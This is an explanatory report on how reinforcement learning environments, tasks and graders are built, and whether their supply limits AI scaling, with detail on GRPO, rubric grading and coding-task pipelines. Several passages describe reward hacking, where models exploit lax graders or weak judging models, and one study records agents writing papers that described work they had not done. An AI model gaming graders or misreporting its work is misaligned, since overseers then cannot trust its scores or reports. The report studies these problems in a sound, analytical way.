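# The supply of reinforcement learning environments and tasks as a limit on AI scaling

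## How reinforcement learning uses tasks, environments and graders

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies apply it to large language models after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning instead needs tasks, software to do them in, and a way to tell whether the model succeeded.

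Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the change in a post that *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces. Pretraining needed a large and varied collection of good internet text. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples, needed conversations written by contract workers. Karpathy wrote that "in this era of reinforcement learning, it is now environments". Most environments have to be built for training, whereas internet text already existed, so people in the industry ask whether a shortage of environments, rather than chips, will limit further gains.

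### One training step

A training run repeats a short cycle thousands of times. The training program draws a batch of tasks from a pool. For each task, the model makes a group of separate attempts, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. An attempt (many papers say "rollout" or "trajectory") may be a single written answer or a long series of actions, such as opening files and running commands, with the software's responses in between. A grader then scores each attempt, often with just 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The program changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the better attempts in each group more likely and the worse ones less likely. The next cycle starts from the changed model.

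The Chinese company DeepSeek published figures for one reinforcement learning run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company trained R1-Zero, a version that skipped supervised fine-tuning, for 10,400 steps. Each step used 512 attempts, 16 at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

To turn scores into weight changes, DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that it had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO gives every attempt a number called its advantage:

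A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the score of attempt i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the scores in its group. Suppose the model makes 8 attempts at a task, and 2 pass with a score of 1 while 6 fail with a score of 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failing attempt gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the passing attempts and less likely to repeat what it did in the failing ones.

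The share of attempts that pass, here 25%, is the model's pass rate on the task. With pass-or-fail scores, the pass rate p determines every advantage in the group. Each pass has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and each fail has an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)). If only one of the eight attempts had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65. If six had passed, each pass would have had an advantage of about +0.58 and each fail about −1.73. A rare success therefore changes the weights more than a common one. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, their scores are identical and the group provides no training signal.

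In the basic version of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. A useless step in a passing attempt is therefore reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem, and only averaging over many attempts separates the two. To keep changes to the model small, GRPO limits how much a shift in a token's probability within one update can count towards the training objective, and it penalises the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

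An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict what score to expect. GRPO uses the group's average score as the expectation instead, which saves the memory the second model would need. However, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often runs with far more attempts per task, because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on the other attempts in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still gives the formula in the same form, with a pass-or-fail score from an automatic check.

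The formula doesn't account for whether the task was worth learning or whether the score was right. If the two passes out of eight had been grading errors, the advantages would have been the same. All the information about what counts as good work comes from the tasks and their graders.

### What the parts are

Barber and Denain describe the industry that makes these parts in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They drew on 18 people at environment startups, leading AI companies and "neolabs" (younger model developers such as Cursor), nine through calls and nine by text or email. Four more people checked the findings without adding to them. The article quotes its sources anonymously. The sample is small and includes people who sell environments, but the sources see contracts and training practices that companies rarely publish.

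Under one definition, an environment consists of the actions open to the model and the software that determines what those actions do. A task is an instruction together with a grader that decides whether, or how far, the model carried it out. The grader can be a program that runs tests, a comparison with a known answer, or another language model that marks the work against a list of criteria. Many research papers call the grader a "verifier".

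For example, a coding environment can contain a code repository, the folder that holds a software project's files and their history. The repository is set to a moment when one of the project's tests fails. The environment also includes an operating system and tools for reading, editing and running the code. The task is to fix the bug that causes the failure. The model looks through the files, edits some of them, perhaps runs the program, and chooses when to stop. The grader then runs the tests and awards a pass if the failing test now succeeds and the tests that worked before still do.

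In a spreadsheet task, for example, the environment could be a working copy of Excel with a sheet of raw sales records, and the task could be to make a pivot table (a summary that groups the records) showing revenue by region. The grader compares the model's table with a reference solution. The same copy of Excel could be used for other tasks, such as making a chart, correcting a formula or merging columns, each with its own instruction and grader. Most mathematics problems need no environment, since the model uses no tools and a program only has to check the final answer.

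*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "world" to mean the distinct repository, document collection, application or website behind an environment. A new bug report on a familiar repository counts only as new content. If the tools or the format of the test results also change, it counts as a new environment in the same world. A new world requires a repository or application that the model has not seen in training. The distinction matters because the 128 software engineering environments in the study came from just 11 repositories.

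Writers use these words loosely. In *RL Environments at Scale*, Will Brown (2025) of Prime Intellect, a company that hosts a public library of environments, defines an environment as a harness with a collection of tasks and rewards. The harness is the program around the model that supplies its tools and carries out its actions. Lee (2026), in *The Training Grounds*, adds the management of stored state and settings such as the limit on turns. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest definition, which includes everything outside the model, even the users and other AI agents it deals with. Barber and Denain point out that in traditional reinforcement learning theory, the reward belongs to the environment and a task is simply a starting position.

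This matters mostly for counting. A copy of an office application may have hundreds of tasks. A coding environment often has only one, because preparing a repository in a particular state takes relatively little work and builders do it again for each bug. A thousand environments could therefore mean a thousand applications with hundreds of thousands of tasks, or a thousand bug fixes from a dozen repositories. Under the rule of He and colleagues, the second collection might contain only a handful of environments. A count of environments is therefore not very informative without the number of tasks and the number of worlds.

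### What companies use them for

The same package of software, tasks and graders has three uses. It can train a model by reinforcement learning, in the cycle described above. It can serve as a benchmark if someone runs a model on the tasks and records its scores without updating its weights. It can also produce examples for supervised training. In that case, the company lets a model attempt the tasks, keeps the attempts that pass, and trains a model to imitate them.

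Brown demonstrates the overlap by using one small environment, WikiSearch, to both train and test a model. WikiSearch consists of a set of questions, a few functions for searching Wikipedia pages to answer them, and a scoring rule. A small model from the Qwen family scored about 55% on it before reinforcement learning and 89% afterwards.

Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the demand. An employee of an environment startup told Barber and Denain that requests for it outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 to 20 times. This is one seller's impression, but the others they interviewed gave no reason to doubt that reinforcement learning requests were more common. The share of supervised training is harder to establish because sellers often cannot see how customers use what they buy. When asked how customers divided their use of environments between generating model solutions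 and reinforcement learning, one founder said that it would be "pretty hard to answer".

Supervised training can work with a single good attempt, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts with different scores and a grader reliable enough to rank them. A company can therefore get value from an environment whose grader is too crude for reinforcement learning, provided that someone can pick out the good attempts. Another founder said that companies behind the frontier lean towards supervised training because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to set up.

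### From mathematics to office work

Mathematics and coding came first, since their results are easy to check. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 averaged 74% on that year's AIME, a competition for strong American school students, against 12% for its predecessor GPT-4o, and its performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning compute. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on questions from mathematics, programming, science and logic, and its score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Training then moved to tasks that require models to take actions. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe copies of shopping and delivery websites, and later copies of programs such as Slack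 and Salesforce that builders can combine into one longer task. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists tool use, web navigation, software engineering and professional workflows among the settings that researchers now train models in. By October 2026 startups were selling simulations of whole occupations. Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, reports on a firm that supplies finance environments to leading AI companies, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, reports on one that builds simulated jobs.

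### Three versions of the bottleneck claim

Barber and Denain call creating tasks and environments a key bottleneck, and warn that without diverse, high-quality ones, extra compute for reinforcement learning could be wasted. They treat three shortages as one, though each could exist without the others.

One possible limit is a shortage of tasks. Kourabi and Patel argue that reinforcement learning needs a steady stream of tasks, and that people must construct most of them from scratch, whereas pretraining could draw on the whole internet. Existing benchmarks typically hold a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, which *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes as enough to measure a model but far too few to train one. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1's pool included 26,000 mathematics problems and 17,000 coding problems. If tasks are the limit, a company will run out of tasks its model can still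 learn from before it runs out of compute.

Alternatively, tasks may be plentiful but too similar. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that models trained in a few narrow environments perform badly outside them, and that the remedy is to train across thousands of diverse ones. All three work at Mechanize, which builds and sells environments. On this view, training a model on another ten thousand bug fixes from the same dozen repositories would raise its scores on those repositories but do little to improve its work elsewhere. One can accept this view and still reject the claim that tasks are scarce. He et al. take roughly this position, since they regard the supply of training data for agents as effectively unbounded now that programs can generate it, and ask which kind is worth spending money on.

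Individual tasks can be poor in quality because the instruction is unclear, the software behaves unlike the real thing, or the grader accepts bad work. A grader that accepts bad work allows reward hacking, in which a model earns a pass without doing the task as intended. A researcher at an AI company told Barber and Denain that many website copies are hastily generated, full of bugs and useless for training. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), who sell RL environments, argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that when a company spends heavily on compute for every task, buying cheaper tasks wastes more money than it saves. Some people expect better environments to make AI progress faster than its recent trend. *Trust me bro just one more RL scale up* (2025) accepts that environments will improve but doubts that progress will speed up, because earlier improvements already helped to produce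 the trend.

The remedies compete for the same money. Erdil and colleagues observe that, on a fixed budget, making more tasks leaves less engineering effort for each, and that generating tasks by program, the cheap way to get volume, also tends to reduce their variety. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed also saw this trade-off as the main difficulty. One founder said that experts who can write tasks are not especially hard to find, but that it is hard to manage them and check their work as the numbers grow.

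## Which kinds of work can be graded automatically

A training run scores millions of attempts, too many for people to read, so a company can only use tasks that a program or another model can grade. Some graders let very little bad work pass, but they can be used in only a few fields, and the graders that work in almost any field let much more of it pass.

### Graders from strictest to loosest

A proof checker, such as Lean, accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from formal rules, so a lucky guess at the answer cannot pass. However, it does not check whether the formal statement matches the intended question or whether the theorem is worth proving. Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, calls pure mathematics the best case for this kind of grading. A theorem is already an exact specification, mathematicians have often examined it for decades,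 and Lean's developers designed the program to resist false proofs. In other fields, someone has to write the specification first. Kruer's example is processor design, where projects anecdotally employ about three specification and validation engineers for every design engineer. Proof checkers can therefore grade work in mathematics, and in software and hardware that justifies the cost of specifying it.

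An exact-answer grader compares the model's final answer with a stored one. It ignores the working, so a model can pass with a guess or with two errors that cancel out. It suits competition mathematics, factual questions and lookups. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the model has to find the five-year growth rates of a list of companies in a copy of the Bloomberg financial terminal. This kind of grading only works if someone knows the answer in advance. *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes competition problems, which need an answer key, from coding tasks that come with tests, which a program can grade even if nobody has solved them.

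Unit tests run the model's code on chosen inputs and check the output. Any solution that behaves correctly on those inputs passes, so unit tests suit competitive programming and most software engineering. They miss bugs in untested cases and don't measure design quality. A researcher at a younger AI company told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs than others.

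For work in business software, the grader can inspect the state of the application after the model stops. It might check that a customer's record has the new address or that an expense report has reached the right manager, regardless of the steps the model took. But it can miss damage in places it doesn't inspect, such as a second record that the model changed by mistake. There can be many such places. For example, EnterpriseOps-Gym, one of the environments that *The Training Grounds* describes, has 164 database tables.

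Some tasks end in a document, which the grader compares with a reference produced by an expert or a stronger model. A program can compare spreadsheet cells, but a judging model has to decide how closely prose matches the reference. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where a judging model scored medical answers from 1 to 10 against a reference answer. The method extends grading to reports and professional advice, but good work can score poorly if it takes a different approach from the reference.

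The loosest grader is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judging model checks one by one or all together. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) reports that each criterion in HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, carries positive or negative points and covers one expectation, such as factual accuracy or telling a patient when to seek urgent help. Rubrics can cover almost any written work, including legal memos and research reports. They miss anything the criteria don't mention, and they depend on the judging model to interpret the criteria correctly. According to *ExecRubrics* (2026), raters interpret vague criteria inconsistently or fall back on a general impression.

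The order describes only how much bad work each grader lets through on the thing it checks, so a stricter grader isn't always better. For example, a rubric can penalise badly organised code that passes every unit test.

### How many tasks each domain has

Barber and Denain's interviewees agreed that mathematics and code have the most tasks. Published counts fit that impression, although they exclude companies' private pools. The mathematics figures below come from a comparison of widely used datasets in *Webscale-RL* (Cen, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The others come mainly from papers that built or trained on the tasks: *No Second Run* (2026) for software engineering, *CUA-Gym* (2026) for computer use, and *Search-on-Graph-R1* (2026) for search.

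| Domain | Usual grader | Reported task pools |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Exact answer, sometimes a proof checker | 40,000 (DeepScaleR); 220,000 (OpenR1-Math) |
| Competitive programming | Unit tests | 17,000 coding problems in DeepSeek-R1's pool |
| Software engineering | Unit tests | 21,336 (SWE-rebench); 220,000 (*No Second Run*) |
| Spreadsheets and customer records | Application state, reference document | 12,000 computer-use tasks of all kinds (*CUA-Gym*) |
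| Web research | Exact answer, rubric | 2,707 to 8,700 questions over databases of facts (*Search-on-Graph-R1*) |
| Medicine | Rubric | 20,000 prompts (Gunjal and colleagues) |
| Laboratory science | Exact answer or rubric for questions; experiments for discoveries | About 20,000 questions, no experiments (Gunjal and colleagues) |
| Law, writing | Rubric | No dedicated dataset in Cen and colleagues' comparison |
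| Management | Mostly later outcomes | No dedicated dataset in Cen and colleagues' comparison |

The supply of automatically graded software engineering tasks has grown quickly. Kourabi and Patel describe the automated process behind SWE-rebench, which began with 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) and kept about 5% of them. *No Second Run* converted more than 84% of the pull requests it collected, producing ten times as many tasks as SWE-rebench. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because SWE-rebench required each pull request to come with tests, whereas *No Second Run* generated its own. Although *No Second Run* used its tasks to record 1.1 million attempts for pretraining rather than for reinforcement learning, its pool contains 220,000 coding tasks with graders.

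The counts for medicine and science make those fields look better covered than they are. The model writes answers to questions and doesn't treat patients or run experiments, so a good score is evidence of good answers and only indirectly of good medicine or science. Office work is also hard to grade automatically. OpenAI's GDPval has more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, including tax returns and client slides, but Kourabi and Patel explain that human experts grade it by choosing between a model's work and a professional's. This grading is useful for a benchmark but expensive as a source of training scores.

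Spending is moving towards the kinds of work with sparser rows in the table. AI companies hire doctors, lawyers and finance professionals through contractor firms to design tasks and specify how to score them. Kourabi and Patel report that spending on photography, music and design has also increased.

### Wei's argument about verification

The AI researcher Jason Wei generalized this pattern in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A team may need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Fact-checking an essay, by contrast, can take longer than writing it. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. This is because a network learns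 most when it can take many training steps and each step carries a lot of information.

In this argument a task is verifiable to the extent that it has five properties:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
- Scale: a grader can check many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the score follows the real quality closely.
- Continuous reward: the score can rank solutions, instead of only dividing them into right and wrong.

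Competition mathematics has four of the five properties. Its answers are beyond dispute, a computer can check thousands of them in seconds, and noise is low apart from lucky guesses. It lacks the fifth, a continuous score, because each answer is either right or wrong, but Wei points out that averaging pass-or-fail scores over many examples gives a continuous measure. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made its gains in competition mathematics with pass-or-fail scores. Packing 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon has all five properties, since solutions can be scored by the size of the outer hexagon. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes and tests solutions automatically, has made progress on problems of this kind.

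Dietary advice is hard to grade automatically. Wei gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits the general population. The result would also be noisy, because people's health changes for many other reasons. A group of 16 proposed diets would need 16 such studies before the model could learn anything from them.

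The law explains where reinforcement learning can be applied more convincingly than it predicts how quickly it will work. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks, but Wei also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The sample therefore contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. Easy checking also doesn't guarantee success. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models), even though code is among the easiest kinds of work to test. Such failures don't contradict the law, because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve" and sets no date, but this also makes it hard to refute.

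Kruer believes that models generalize only to tasks close to those they trained on. If so, having some gradable tasks in a field is not enough, because each new kind of task needs its own careful specification. Few people are expert both in a field and in writing specifications, which would limit the supply of tasks. Kruer gives no measurements for this, and the claim about generalization is contested.

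### Making more work gradable

Wei also observes that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work beforehand, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics problem or a test suite for a coding problem. Researchers have looked for ways to do the same in other fields.

One source is text that already exists. Cen and colleagues, most of them at Salesforce, noted that reinforcement learning datasets held fewer than 10 billion tokens while pretraining used more than a trillion, and set out to convert the second into the first. Their process, Webscale-RL, has four stages:

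1. A model discards web pages that are mostly menus and boilerplate, or that lack the context needed to check an answer.
2. Another model assigns each remaining document to a domain and gives it up to three readers with different interests, such as a patient and a health journalist.
3. A model writes questions that each reader might ask. Each question must make sense without the document and have a short answer, such as a date, a name or a number.
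4. A final check removes questions whose answers the document doesn't support, and questions that give the answer away.

About a million documents yielded 1.2 million question-answer pairs in more than nine domains, including commerce and lifestyle, which other datasets mostly neglect. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 150,000 of the pairs raised its average score across seven benchmarks from 47.6 to 52.1. Continued pretraining on the source documents raised it to 48.3, or to 48.7 when the documents were first cleaned up with the best available method. The largest gain was in mathematics, where the MATH500 score rose from 47.6 to 58.0. The two coding scores rose by half a point or less.

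Cen and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning matched continued pretraining with up to 100 times fewer tokens. They counted only the tokens in the original documents, not those the model generated in its attempts during training, so the saving is in source text rather than computing. They acknowledge that using a model to grade those attempts added substantial overhead. The method adds new subjects, but every task is still a question with a short answer. For example, a question about a company's revenue in a given year is easy to extract from a business article, but the judgement behind the company's strategy is not. Cen and colleagues describe the shortage of good coding material as something to fix, and *No Second Run* has since shown that code repositories can yield executable tasks on a large scale.

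Rubrics can grade longer answers. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, using a reference answer as a guide. In one version of the method, a judging model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the score is

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if not, and w_j is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, while avoiding a known pitfall counted for 0.9. Given one criterion of each kind, a response that missed only the important one would score 2.2 / 2.9, or about 0.76. Another version gave the judging model the whole rubric and asked for a single overall score. It worked better, and beat training on a judging model's unaided scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench.

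A smaller experiment in the same paper trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts with rubrics from different sources. Models trained with physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for rubrics written by a model with access to reference answers and 32.0% for rubrics the model wrote without them. A fixed list of general criteria also did worse than rubrics specific to each prompt. So experts may not need to write the rubrics, but someone still has to supply a good answer for each task, or something else that contains the expertise. *GAPS* (2025) generates its criteria from clinical guidelines, partly because the weights in HealthBench reflect individual judgement with no formal link to medical evidence. Fields without such written standards would need another source.

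GRPO needs scores that differ within a group of answers, and rubrics can provide them. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore keeps partial credit instead of reducing the rubric to pass or fail, so better answers score higher even when none is perfect. This provides the continuous reward on Wei's list.

Keeping noise in the grades low is harder. Later results from Scale AI cast doubt on part of the gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported in 2025, because they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge both in training and in their main evaluation. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and compared its scores with those of three much stronger models. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising, while the stronger models' scores soon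 levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical model peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. When trained with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it improved until the end of training.

The rubrics remained flawed even with a better judge. When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge during training, strong judging models still preferred the trained model's answers if they had the rubric and the original model's answers if they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, relevant and concise. Mahmoud and colleagues tested one family of small models on rubrics that mostly reward including particular content, so better-designed rubrics might do better. But the result means that a count of rubric tasks overstates the supply of useful ones.

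A third approach is to wait for the real outcome. The result of a drug trial is a better measure of a drug than any rubric, but Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, point out that trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, and ask whether computer simulation could shorten them. Builders could also use old decisions whose outcomes are known, but history only records what followed from the choice people made, and the model may have read about the outcome in pretraining. Unpublished work avoids the pretraining problem, and researchers have begun to use it in evaluations.

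### The gap between verifiable and open-ended work

In the same essay, published on November 10, 2026, Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". They are discussing measures of AI's ability to do AI research, most of which use tasks with easily checked results. They accept that AI has made rapid progress on those tasks.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent got one question, six days and $3,000 in model credit. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their work scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within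 ten hours and left more than half of the credit unspent.

Other tests had similar results. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a benchmark in which scientists at US national laboratories proposed follow-ups to their own research and set conditions that a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 135 papers. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement.

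The agents in Owen and Bye's test fell far short even though a program could have graded them on their goal, better performance after training. They lacked a good idea, and a shortage of automatic graders doesn't fully explain that.

Some evidence goes against the claim. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent completed the long and messy job of building a simple iPhone app and publishing it in Apple's App Store, with one avoidable human intervention. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, though the models mostly failed to choose better questions. Hall and Myers also cite an analysis that found AI's skill at directing experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds a human expert baseline.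 The harness may explain some of the failures. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a reprint of a Nature Portfolio article, reports that some experts thought the agents in the two-paper study had too few guardrails. But Kirgis and colleagues had repeated one of their tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and seen nearly all the same failures.

Together, the studies are good evidence that a gap exists, at least in research. They are much weaker evidence that it is growing, because each measures open-ended work at one point in time and none tracks both kinds of task over time. The evidence is also less independent than it looks, since Kapoor and Narayanan helped run the two-paper study.

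For training, the effort of grading may matter as much as the size of the gap. Comparing a group of 16 attempts at one of those research questions would require 16 six-day projects and 16 expert reviews. Judging models might take over some of the reviewing. In the two-paper study, the AI reviewers consulted by the agents raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. But they never accepted a draft in dozens of rounds, so it is unclear whether they would have recognised a good paper.

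## Coding tasks built from software repositories

Software engineering has a large supply of graded tasks because developers already produce most of what a task needs. On the code-sharing site GitHub, a user describes a problem in an issue, and a developer submits a pull request with a fix and often tests for it. A task builder can use the issue as the instruction, the tests as the grader and the fix as a reference solution. The benchmark SWE-bench established this approach in 2023. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) applied it to training with 2,438 tasks, and the largest pool in 2026 has more than 800,000.

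### From an old change to a task

Suppose users complain that a date library rejects 29 February in leap years, and a developer merges a fix. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, describe a fairly typical way to turn such a change into a task:

1. **Choose the change.** The pipeline looks for merged pull requests that resolve an issue, add or modify tests, and belong to a repository with a permissive licence. It separates the new leap-year test from the corrected code.
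2. **Rebuild the old software.** An AI agent tries to install the library and everything it depends on inside a container, an isolated copy of an operating system that other machines can reproduce. It reads the error messages and tries again until the project's tests run. To save money, the agent works out the installation once per repository, and the pipeline reuses it for other changes.
3. **Sort the tests.** The pipeline adds the new test to the old code and runs the whole test suite, then applies the fix and runs it again. The leap-year test fails the first time and passes the second, which makes it a FAIL_TO_PASS test. Tests for ordinary dates pass both times, so they are PASS_TO_PASS tests. The first kind shows whether a model has solved the problem, and the second whether it has broken anything else.
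4. **Check the instruction.** Three judging models read the issue, and the task survives only if all three find it specific enough to implement.
5. **Confirm the result.** The pipeline repeats the test runs three times and drops the task if any outcome changes. This also confirms that the reference solution passes reliably.

In training, the model gets the old code and the issue. Builders usually hide the new tests and delete the later history, which contains the fix.

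Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, report that the median task in their Scale-SWE pool has 68 PASS_TO_PASS tests but only two FAIL_TO_PASS tests. Most of the tests therefore check that the change hasn't broken existing behavior, and only a couple check whether the fix itself works.

Many pull requests have no linked issue, so a model has to write the instruction. The developer's own description is a poor substitute because it is usually written after the fix and may give away the solution. Zhao and colleagues also show the writing model the tests, since a test may call a function whose name only the original developer knew. Leaks are still common in such tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues checked 509 model-written instructions from their own pipeline and found that 23% revealed some detail of the implementation, although only 2.4% gave away the solution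 outright.

### How many changes survive

Few pull requests become tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues published the count at each stage:

| Stage | Pull requests left | Share of previous stage | Repositories left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests collected | 29,511,758 | – | 145,306 |
| Include tests | 8,593,722 | 29% | 101,958 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 | 9% | 50,797 |
| In a suitable repository | 583,809 | 72% | 21,692 |
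| Software builds and a test goes from fail to pass | 41,349 | 7% | 4,006 |
| Issue is clear enough | 33,049 | 80% | 3,701 |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 | 97% | 3,617 |

About one pull request in 920 became a task. More effort could recover part of the loss at the 7% stage, where the agent had one try at each repository and succeeded with only about 20%. In a separate trial on 103 tasks with known installations, the best-performing setup succeeded on 27% of tasks with one try and 63% with ten.

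*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), mostly by members of Alibaba's Qwen team, started with 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025 and filtered them to about a million candidates. An agent then tried to build an environment for each candidate. It could switch between the broken and fixed versions to check its work, and write a new test if the existing ones were hard to run. It succeeded with 75.9% of the candidates. The resulting pool is the largest, with 807,693 tasks. That is 25 times as many as SWE-rebench V2 obtained from a similar number of pull requests, which shows how much the effort put into building each environment can matter. A judging agent rated the pool's quality as about equal to that of the original SWE-rebench, but it matched human labels only 79% of the time.

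A strict pipeline can reject most of its candidates even when the software builds. *SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu et al., 2026) ran tests before and after 102,582 changes to popular Python projects and kept 2,308 of the changes, or 2.2%. Setup failed for only 2.5%, while 74.5% showed no improvement in the tests. None of the 294 candidates from the code formatter Black became a task.

Costs are hard to compare because each team counts different things. Badertdinov and colleagues estimate that their installation agent used about $1,900 of model calls, but building the containers also took 26,400 machine-hours. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports spending of $891,000 to turn 572,114 pull requests into the 45,320 environments of its OpenSWE pool, or about $20 per environment. Having a model attempt the tasks and selecting those of useful difficulty cost another $576,000. About 9,000 tasks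 remained, so the full cost was roughly $160 per task kept.

The table below compares the main task pools. The storage figures for the first three come from Liang and colleagues' comparison, and the per-task figures are total storage divided by the number of tasks.

| Pool | Tasks | Repositories | Tasks per repository | Storage or building cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym (2024) | 2,438 | 11 | 222 | 6 TB (2.5 GB per task) |
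| R2E-Gym, subset (2025) | 4,578 | 10 | 458 | 4 TB (0.9 GB per task) |
| SWE-smith (2025) | 50,137 | 128 | 392 | 295 GB (6 MB per task) |
| SWE-rebench (2025) | 21,336 | about 3,500 | 6 | – |
| SWE-rebench V2 (2026) | 32,079 | 3,617 | 9 | 29 TB (0.9 GB per task) |
| SWE-Next (2026) | 2,308 | 311 | 7 | 639 GB (0.3 GB per task) |
| OpenSWE (2026) | 45,320 | 12,800 | 4 | $891,000 ($20 per task) |
| Scale-SWE (2026) | 100,000 | 5,200 | 19 | – |
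| SWE-Universe (2026) | 807,693 | 52,960 | 15 | – |

### Few repositories or many

The early pools drew many tasks from a few repositories because each new repository required another difficult installation. SWE-Gym also released 64,689 issues from 358 repositories without environments, so the shortage was of working installations rather than bug reports. R2E-Gym got more tasks from each repository by using individual commits (saved changes) and having a model write the instructions and any missing tests. *ThunderSync* (2026) describes how SWE-smith inserts bugs into working code and keeps those that make existing tests fail. One installation can then serve hundreds of tasks, which explains the 6 MB per task.

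The drawback is that the bugs are less varied. Zhao and colleagues used a model to sort the bugs in several pools into ten types. SWE-smith's bugs were mostly logic errors, and SWE-Gym's also covered a narrow range, while Scale-SWE's were spread across all ten types.

Drawing tasks from many repositories adds variety, but installing those repositories then becomes the limit. In *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026), an agent built working environments for all of the small repositories tested, 83% of the medium-sized ones and 57.5% of the large ones. Success also varies by programming language. In a trial, the model that built SWE-Universe succeeded with 85% of Python changes but only 57.5% of those in C or C++. SWE-rebench V2 also leaves out systems that need several services or an external database, because each environment has to fit in one container. Small, self-contained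 projects therefore probably make up a larger share of these pools than of the software that professional engineers maintain.

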